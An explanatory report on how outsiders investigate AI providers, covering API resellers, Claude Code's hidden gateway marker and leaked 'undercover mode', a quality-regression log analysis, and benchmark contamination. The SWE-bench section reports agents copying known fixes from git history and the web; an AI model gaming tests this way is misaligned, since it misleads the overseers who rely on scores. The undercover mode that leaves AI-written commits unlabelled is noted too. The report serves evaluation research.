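In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the answers and reasoning steps of official models, then tested ten resellers. The classifier recognised 97% of replies from the official GPT-5 as GPT-5. One reseller matched that figure, but only 13% of the worst reseller's replies were recognised as GPT-5. One reseller charged 63% more for GPT-4o than the amount calculated from its published prices and reported usage. The results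 only describe the resellers at the time of testing, and the researchers anonymised them, so customers can't use the study to avoid the bad ones.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, using factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. The test flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official API and two of the ten that charged the same or more, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy in their 24 endpoints. Both samples are small and neither is random, so it remains unclear whether resellers with lower prices are more likely to substitute models.

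Wu and colleagues also repeated their test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, and seven gained or lost a flag. Some resellers may have changed their service in between, and some results near the threshold may have crossed it by chance. An investigator should therefore repeat a test on another day before publishing an accusation, and a customer shouldn't assume that a reseller that passed once will pass again.

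In their billing, five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. They may have added a long hidden prompt or inflated the count. A hidden prompt could also change the answers without any substitution, which is one reason Wu and colleagues don't claim to identify the model behind an endpoint.

Resellers can also distort safety research. In one jailbreak test by Zhang and colleagues, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who had tested Gemini through one of these resellers would have reported it as safer than it was. For another model and attack, one reseller's version scored higher than the official one, though both scores were very low (0.04 and 0.02). Anyone checking a company's safety claim should therefore use the company's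 official API if possible, and otherwise compare the reseller's version with it before and during the study.

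## Inspecting client software and usage logs

Statistical tests work only on what a model returns. With a coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code, an investigator can also read the client's code, record the requests it sends and review the sessions it saves.

Client code, session logs and saved reasoning all have gaps. Companies usually ship the code in minified form, with shortened names and no comments. Zechner (2025) added a few lines of JavaScript to Claude Code that copied every request and response to a file. Claude Code also saved its sessions to disk, but he found that those files left out the system prompt, the tools and the calls to Haiku, a smaller Claude model. Saved reasoning can be missing too. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes finding a 600-character signature and no text. The signature contains the reasoning,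 encrypted with a key that only Anthropic has.

Finding a function in the code doesn't show that it ever runs, since companies ship unfinished features and features they switch on for only some users. The inspector has to find where the rest of the program calls the function, work out what triggers it, and run the program with and without the trigger. A captured request that contains the function's result is the best evidence, though it doesn't show what the company's servers do with the request.

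### The marker in Claude Code's date line

On 30 June 2026 the developer Thereallo published *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, an analysis of Claude Code version 2.1.196 that began as a privacy check. It showed that the program could hide information in the punctuation of one sentence in its prompt, "Today's date is 2026-06-30." A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, had exposed the feature first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

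Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but customers can set a different address in ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, for example to go through their employer's gateway or a reseller. If they did, Claude Code compared the address with lists of 147 domains and 11 keywords. It replaced the ordinary apostrophe in "Today's" with a curly one if the address matched a domain, a second lookalike if it matched a keyword, and a third if it matched both. The program also checked the computer's time zone and wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens if the zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. Four apostrophes and two date formats give eight combinations, or three bits of information.

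Most of the keywords were names of Chinese AI companies and their services, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The domains included large Chinese companies and sites that appeared to resell access to Claude. The first domain entry was "cn", and the code matched any address ending in a listed domain, so it flagged every gateway with a .cn address. Anthropic had scrambled both lists with a simple method that hid them from a text search but was easy to undo.

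Thereallo traced the function to the part of the program that assembles the prompt and confirmed that the program carried Anthropic's digital signature. The marker was inactive on Thereallo's own machine, which used no custom address. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) reproduced the function's output for five combinations of address and time zone. The address deepseek.cn with the Shanghai time zone gave the third lookalike and the slashes, as expected from the code. He also found the marker in versions 2.1.91, 2.1.92 and 2.1.196 of the program, but not in 2.1.90.

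Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so he hadn't shown that a marked request reached Anthropic. A request sent through a reseller goes to the reseller first, which could change the prompt before passing it on. An investigator also needs the raw bytes rather than a screenshot or copied text. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that the characters look alike in common fonts and that an editor may convert them when someone copies the text.

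Anthropic soon confirmed the main finding. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote on X that the marker was "an experiment we launched in March" against unauthorised resellers and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the marker, and would do so in the next day's release.

The marker was in public versions for about three months. It first shipped in version 2.1.91 on 2 April, so "launched in March" may refer to internal work. The website Agentpedia reports that version 2.1.197 removed it at the start of July and that the changelog did not mention the removal. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that US export restrictions of 12 June may have prompted the marker, but it had shipped ten weeks earlier.

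### Why "backdoor" was too strong

On 8 July, a notice in a vulnerability database managed by China's industry ministry warned that Claude Code could send sensitive information to a remote server without the user's consent, and told users of versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 to uninstall or upgrade. CBS News covered the warning in *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code. The reply did not address whether the warning was accurate.

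A backdoor is normally a hidden way into a system, but the marker only sent information out. Penligent found no evidence that it uploaded files, stole passwords, ran commands or identified individual devices. Schmalbach declined to call it proven spyware and preferred the term "covert route fingerprinting". He said the marker didn't detect VPNs, because it checked only the configured address and the time zone. The regulator was right about consent, because Anthropic had not told customers that the program classified their gateway and time zone. LegitMichel777 warned that a tool with access to files and commands could be used for far worse. That is a reason to inspect such tools closely, but Claude Code poses this risk with or without the marker.

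Anthropic's explanation fits the contents of the lists well. Thereallo had guessed the same motive before Shihipar's post and objected mainly to the secrecy. Anyone seriously trying to copy Claude could evade the check by changing the address or the time zone, so it would mostly catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". No public evidence shows whether Anthropic acted against any account because of the marker.

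### The leaked source code and "undercover mode"

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Developers had already reverse-engineered the tool, which had led to a takedown notice. But the leak gave outsiders a much easier way to read the program, and it included the programmers' comments, which explained some of the reasons behind the code.

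Readers picked out an "undercover mode", among other parts. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, by finisky, quotes examples of commit messages (notes programmers attach to code changes) that the model must never write. One mentions "Claude Capybara", an internal codename, and another credits Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. According to a comment in the code, the program adds these instructions even for users who have turned off its other instructions about git, the software that records code changes.

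Finisky goes beyond what the code shows and concludes that the examples "almost certainly come from real incidents" in which someone leaked a codename and the team held a postmortem. They may, but a careful programmer could also have made them up in advance. The mode was probably meant for Anthropic's own staff, since customers have no internal codenames to leak. Anthropic does not appear to have commented on the mode.

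The text supports the complaint that Anthropic wanted some AI-written contributions to public code to go unlabelled. It doesn't show how many there were, and outsiders would struggle to count them because the mode omits the labels they would search for.

The leak also contained a defence against distillation that could insert descriptions of fake tools into the prompt. ModemGuides' *Claude Code Leak* cites the security researcher Alex Kim, who found that this happened only when four conditions were true at once. A second defence ran only for Anthropic's own staff. Someone who read only the function that inserts the fake tools could have accused Anthropic of using it on customers who never met the conditions. Leaked code also goes out of date quickly, and the date marker, for example, first shipped two days after the leak.

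### A log analysis of 6,852 sessions

Investigators can read a program's code to learn what it can do, and saved sessions to learn how it behaved in use. On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained on Claude Code's GitHub page that February updates had made the tool unusable for complex engineering. The complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions, according to VibecodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She posted as StellarAccident, an account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traced to her through LinkedIn.

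The logs belonged to a programmer named Ben Vanik, although the analysis is usually called Laurenzo's. Vanik posted a report with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), and noted that Claude had produced it from his data. The report covers 6,852 session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. The files contain 17,871 thinking blocks (passages of the model's reasoning) and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command).

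The best-known figure, the number of files Claude read per edit, was 6.6 up to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 24.2% and then 33.7%. Vanik interrupted the model 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the third.

These changes are large, but the baseline is unreliable. The 6.2% represents 72 edits, so the first period contained only about 1,160, compared with nearly 15,000 in the third. The weekly ratio was also unstable, falling from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second. Vanik had lost the detailed logs for most of January, when he says the tool was working as he expected.

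His work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one system, and in early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. Different tasks need different amounts of reading, so some of the fall may not be due to the model.

The count from Vanik's script is even weaker evidence. The script, which stopped Claude from ending its work early or disclaiming responsibility for errors, was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he seems to have written it only after the problems started, in which case it couldn't have caught anything earlier. The totals are also inconsistent, since the five categories of violation add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. Anyone relying on a report written by a language model should recalculate its figures from the logs.

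Files read per edit also measures behaviour, not whether the finished code was correct. A similar problem came up in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers between its March and June versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". GPT-4's score collapsed because its habitual answer had changed, but it had probably never been able to do the task. Vanik's interruptions are better evidence of lost quality because he made them when he thought the work was wrong, although he may also have become quicker to step in once he distrusted the tool.

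### What visible thinking measures

Vanik attributes the decline in quality to reduced reasoning. Anthropic began hiding the text of thinking blocks in early March, increasing the share hidden from 1.5% on 5 March to 100% by 12 March. Vanik claims that this "correlates precisely" with the decline.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny on GitHub and the forum Hacker News. He said that the change affected only the display and did not reduce the model's reasoning. The saved sessions no longer contained the reasoning text, so Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it analysed them.

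That is a good answer to the claim about hiding, but it doesn't address Vanik's estimate of the length of the hidden reasoning, which was based on the signatures. In the 7,146 blocks that still had text, signature length closely matched text length, with a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February. All the text was still visible then, so hiding it can't explain the drop. But the visible text is only a summary of the reasoning, according to McCanna, which weakens the estimate.

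Cherny didn't dispute the late-February figure. He named two changes that would have affected it. Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason, on 9 February, and Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium on 3 March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a fall in February.

bcherny later read five transcripts from another user, who had been running at high effort. He reported that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, and had been correct on the turns with deep reasoning. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. The user tried this and soon reported similar failures. Five transcripts picked because they went wrong can't show how common the fault was, but they support the report's basic idea that too little reasoning led to bad work.

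By then Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's complaint, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and weakening the model to conserve it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that a company spokesperson denied degrading models to cope with demand.

### Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April

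Three weeks after Laurenzo's complaint, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that Claude Code had got worse. It gave three causes, all in the software around the model. Developers who used the model directly through the API were not affected.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude less intelligent, and most never changed the setting back |
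| A bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself |
| A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one of Anthropic's tests |

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". But the postmortem explains much less of Vanik's data. His logs end on 1 April, before the third change and only a week into the second. The first change may not have affected him much, because he wrote on Hacker News that he had seen the problem with effort set to maximum. His ratio of reads to edits had also fallen to about 3 by the second half of February, before any of the three changes. That drop may have come from adaptive thinking,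 the new Opus 4.6 model or his own change of workload, none of which the postmortem covers.

| Claim in the report | How it held up |
|---|---|
| Claude Code became worse in March | Confirmed, with two of the three causes starting that month |
| The model was reasoning much less by late February | Plausible; Cherny named a change that would have had this effect, but Anthropic published no figures |
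| Hiding the reasoning went along with the fall in quality | Misleading; the report's own figures put most of the fall before the hiding |
| Anthropic rationed reasoning according to demand | Not supported; Anthropic denied it, and the hourly figures are noisy |
| Less reasoning made the model read fewer files | Unresolved |

The claim about demand is based on differences between hours of the day. After Anthropic hid the reasoning, estimated reasoning was higher during US working hours than outside them, the opposite of what Vanik had expected. The most striking result, at 1 am, was based on only 13 thinking blocks.

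Anthropic's own tests missed the faults for several reasons. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Many employees were using test versions of Claude Code instead of the public one. The memory bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested public builds. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, and the company needed more than a week to find it. Anthropic had tested the word limits for weeks without seeing a drop. It found the 3% loss only after it widened the tests and removed the lines of the prompt one at a time.

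Anthropic had published a similar postmortem in September 2025, after an earlier wave of complaints. The company attributed the problems to three overlapping bugs, including one that sent some requests to servers configured for longer conversations. Its tests had missed that decline too. The bugs were in the systems that run the models, so nobody could have found them by inspecting Claude Code.

The faults of 2026 were easier for outsiders to investigate, because Claude Code sent the effort level, the command to delete old reasoning and the word limits to the API. Someone who had recorded its outgoing requests, as Zechner did, could probably have seen the delete command repeated on every turn after an idle hour. Vanik recorded traffic, but he describes using it only to check that the responses contained no visible reasoning. Users could also have installed an older version of Claude Code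 and given both versions the same tasks. If only the newer one did badly, they would have known that the cause was in the client, not the model.

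## Checking benchmark scores for contamination and selective reporting

Anthropic's own tests missed the faults in Claude Code. Published test scores can also mislead, usually by making a model look better than it is. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. A score overstates a model's ability if test questions or answers appeared in the model's training data (benchmark contamination), if the model can look up the answers during the test, or if the company tried many versions and reported only the best.

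Companies use these scores to judge how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking progress in autonomous programming as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published later that year, says such results also inform the company's decisions about deployment and safety.

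An inflated score on a programming or hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the company may add safeguards it doesn't need. Contamination is more worrying in a test of honesty or refusals, like the one behind xAI's rule on lying, because a good score makes the model look safer. Faulty tasks are the bigger problem in tests of dangerous abilities, because those that mark correct work as wrong make the model seem further from a danger threshold than it is.

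### Tests for contamination

| Test | What the investigator compares | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Date split | Scores on questions from before and after the end of the model's training data | The newer questions are no harder |
| Parallel questions | Scores on the public questions and on newly written ones of the same kind | The two sets are equally difficult |
| Reworded copies | Scores on the original questions and on versions with different names, numbers or phrasing | The changes don't make the questions harder |
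| Original order | The probability the model gives to the questions in their published order and in shuffled orders | The published order is arbitrary |
| Membership inference | How predictable the model finds the test text and similar text it hasn't seen | The two texts differ only in whether the model trained on them |
| Recall | The model's attempt to complete a test item from a short hint, and the real item | Neither the hint nor general knowledge gives away the rest |

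The order test and membership inference usually need the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which many providers don't return. The other tests work with black-box access.

Reworded copies are easy to make and keep the difficulty nearly constant, as long as the new numbers are about as large as the old ones, since models do worse with larger numbers even when the reasoning is the same. However, a model that learned the method from a leaked solution may also solve the reworded copy, so the test can miss contamination.

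The order test works because a benchmark is usually a single file, and a model that trained on the file may have learned the order of its questions. The investigator calculates the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the model didn't train on the file, the published order is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 100, so the chance of a false alarm, where it comes first by luck, is 1%. The test won't detect questions that entered the training data one by one from scattered web pages.

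Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular text was in a model's training data, typically by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. For a single benchmark question, it gives weak evidence at best. Critics object that text can be predictable for other reasons. A school maths problem in stock phrasing will score as familiar whether or not it was in the training data, and a text that appeared once among trillions of tokens may leave hardly any trace. Investigators often use recent text for comparison because it can't have been in the training data, but its topics and vocabulary also differ, so the test may be detecting the text's age instead.

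### The Codeforces check of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He tried it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021.

The model solved all 10 old problems and none of the 10 newer ones. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if a problem's age made no difference. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 problems from 20, and only one of them consists of all the old problems, so the one-sided p-value is 1 in 184,756, or about 0.000005.

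Luck is therefore an implausible explanation, but the newer problems might have been harder. Suppose GPT-4 had a 90% chance of solving each old problem and a 10% chance of solving each new one. Even without contamination, it would solve all the old problems and none of the new ones about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Horace He chose problems that Codeforces rated as easy, which makes a difference in difficulty less likely but doesn't rule it out. On larger sets of problems, GPT-4's success rate was also much lower for problems published after September 2021, at every level of difficulty, so contamination is the more likely explanation.

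Someone repeating the check today should use problems from many different months. A gradual increase in difficulty would lower the scores gradually, whereas contamination should produce a sudden drop near the model's training cutoff. Running two models with different cutoff dates on the same problems also helps. If each model's score drops at its own cutoff, difficulty alone can't explain the drops. Web search has to be off, since a model that can search has no real cutoff.

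### GSM1k and freshly written questions

GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By April 2024 the top models scored over 95% on it. To find out how much of that score came from memorisation, the data company Scale AI paid people to write a new set in the same style, GSM1k, without help from language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In the first version, the new set had 1,250 problems and accuracy dropped by up to 13%. In the revised version, it has 1,205 problems and the drops are up to 8%.

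Most of the work went into matching the new problems' difficulty to GSM8k's. The writers saw three GSM8k problems with a given number of steps and wrote new ones with the same number. The researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. When testers saw four GSM8k problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

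Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, but their training data may still have been contaminated. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them.

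They also measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8k questions. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorised questions therefore probably explain only part of the drop. Developers might also have kept whichever training runs did best on GSM8k, which would inflate the score even if no questions had leaked into the training data.

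Even with over a thousand new questions, a small drop in score may be due to chance. For a model that gets 80% right, chance can produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between its scores on 1,205 new problems and on the 1,319 in GSM8k's test set. A hobbyist with 100 new questions would need a gap of roughly 8 points to be fairly confident that it wasn't chance.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

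Companies can also get a misleading score without contamination by choosing which model to submit. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score for its Maverick model. Users questioned the result, and LMArena published more than 2,000 of the match-ups behind it.

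The version of Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The leaderboard version's answers were longer, used more formatting and often contained emoticons. LMArena also planned to test the standard version and publish the results, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

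There was also a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, called this "simply not true", as reported in ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. The match-ups couldn't confirm or rule out the rumour, since they showed only how the model wrote.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview and notes that LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His account, which may be second-hand, supports the complaint about selective submission but not the rumour about training on test questions.

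Investigators can look for this kind of substitution by comparing the full name on a leaderboard with the name of the released model. The Arena entry was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and the word "Experimental" was a good reason to check whether the public version behaved the same way.

### Private variants and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the weeks before the Llama 4 launch. The total was 43 including the Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 private variants between January and March. LMArena did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

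The researchers got these counts by collecting about 5,800 Arena match-ups. Their data included the models' answers about their own identity, which are unreliable, so the counts may be slightly off. LMArena didn't dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score includes some random error because only a limited number of people have voted. If the errors follow a normal curve, a single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true score, while the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores is about 2.0 standard deviations above the true score.

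Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the real Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true level by luck.

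LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the real gain is smaller, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible because random error shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena also said that the two copies' scores differed by no more than the expected noise. That is true, but a company benefits from noise when it can keep the higher score.

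LMArena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, which suggested much larger gains. The paper reports these gains inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. According to LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the simulation mixes real differences in quality between variants with luck. Helping a company find its best variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark, so only the part of the score due to luck is misleading. The size of the simulated gain also depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed.

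New votes gradually correct a score inflated by luck. If the score rests on 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will remove roughly half of the excess. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. That should help readers who check the leaderboard later, but a company can still advertise the higher score on launch day. New votes wouldn't have corrected Maverick's score, because voters did prefer the customised model.

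Another part of the dispute is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The paper puts fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and models with only open weights at 29.7%, which adds up to 38.6%.

The two sides also disagree about whether all companies had the same opportunity to test variants privately. LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew they could submit them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they disclosed that Cohere had submitted models to the Arena. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in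 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The paper is most reliable in its count of Meta's variants and least reliable in its estimates of how much the variants helped.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A score can also be hard to trust if the company had the answers. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems that many people thought were secret. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark".

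On 18 January 2025, a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that the four earlier versions of the FrontierMath paper hadn't mentioned OpenAI and that mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. It also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and solutions. By 21 January, Fortune had covered the dispute in Meyer's *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (2025).

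Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that "we made a mistake" in not being more open. He confirmed that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. The post's author had doubted that any agreement stopped OpenAI from training on them, but Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to, though only verbally.

He also said that Epoch had a holdout set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Another commenter found a Reddit post in which Epoch's lead mathematician said that Epoch was still developing this set and had not yet verified the 25% score. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later confirmed that the set was unfinished. OpenAI owned all 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions.

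The formal statement also made clear that Epoch had needed permission to name OpenAI in public but had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. This corrected the impression that the contract had forced Epoch to keep the funding secret from contributors.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine. But as commenters on the post pointed out, OpenAI could run the problems on many experimental models and keep the changes that raised the score, which a promise not to train on the answers doesn't rule out.

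The holdout set is a reasonable check, but with 50 problems it can detect only large differences. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems, its holdout score would have to be about 12% or lower for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Anyone using this method should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and make the holdout big enough to detect it.

### Future fixes in SWE-bench

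SWE-bench tests whether an AI agent can fix real bugs in open-source software. The agent gets a bug report and the code as it was before the bug was fixed, and it succeeds if its own fix passes a set of hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers checked for fairness.

In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents could sometimes read the answer during the test. The copy of the code given to the agents included its git history, which should have ended before the fix. In some tasks the history contained later changes, and an agent that listed them all could find the fix and copy it. In one transcript, an agent working on the testing tool pytest noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it needed to apply the same fix.

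The SWE-bench team removed the later history and said that the problem had affected a tiny fraction of runs. This claim was less certain than it sounded, because the team had made only a quick preliminary search. One member said that only recent models seemed to exploit the loophole, which suggested that it would matter more as models improved.

The strongest outside evidence of the past year that models copy known benchmark answers is Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which Cursor published in 2026. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, working on the harder SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful fixes were copies of the known answer. The agent usually found the answer on the public web. It sometimes found it in the git history, which was still possible because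 Cursor's copies of the tasks predated the SWE-bench team's correction.

In the second part of the work, Jain removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and reran the tests. This is more convincing than the AI audit, because an AI auditor can misread a transcript.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary set-up | Sealed set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
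| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Blocking the internet also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, which could explain part of the drop. But the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks, so the lack of documentation probably had little effect. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark and has an interest in discrediting public ones. However, its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and on the multilingual test it went from slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 to clearly behind.

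Opus 4.8 depended on copying less than the 63% figure suggests. If the model passed 87.1% of the tasks and copied 63% of those answers, it copied on about 55% of all tasks. But its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look up answers, so it could apparently have passed roughly three quarters of the tasks it copied on anyway, either by solving the problem or by remembering the fix from training.

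### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Sealing the test doesn't help if the model has already learned the answers. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* reports that leading models could name the file containing the bug up to 76% of the time from the bug report alone, without seeing the code. Strong hints in some bug reports and the models' knowledge of popular software could also contribute to this result, so it needs a comparison. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025), the models tested were given no information about the project and were six times better at finding the files to edit on SWE-bench Verified than on the comparison tasks.

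In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. It had used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, with varied prompts and hints. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID. Such recall is very hard to explain without exposure in training. But OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model recalled, so nobody can calculate from these results how much each model's score was inflated.

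The other reason was faulty marking. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required a detail missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge failed them all, it could score at most about 84%.

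Nearly impossible tasks can reveal contamination, because a model that passes one may have information it shouldn't have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting that the software's developers had added in a later version. The hidden tests required that setting, but the task description didn't mention it. Outsiders can look for similar evidence wherever transcripts are public.

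OpenAI had a possible motive for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). But OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Its automated review counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human reviewers counted 249. By then the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score that high is suspicious if over a quarter of the tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too easy to pass, though, and models may guess their way through others. The copying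 that Jain found is another likely reason for the high scores.

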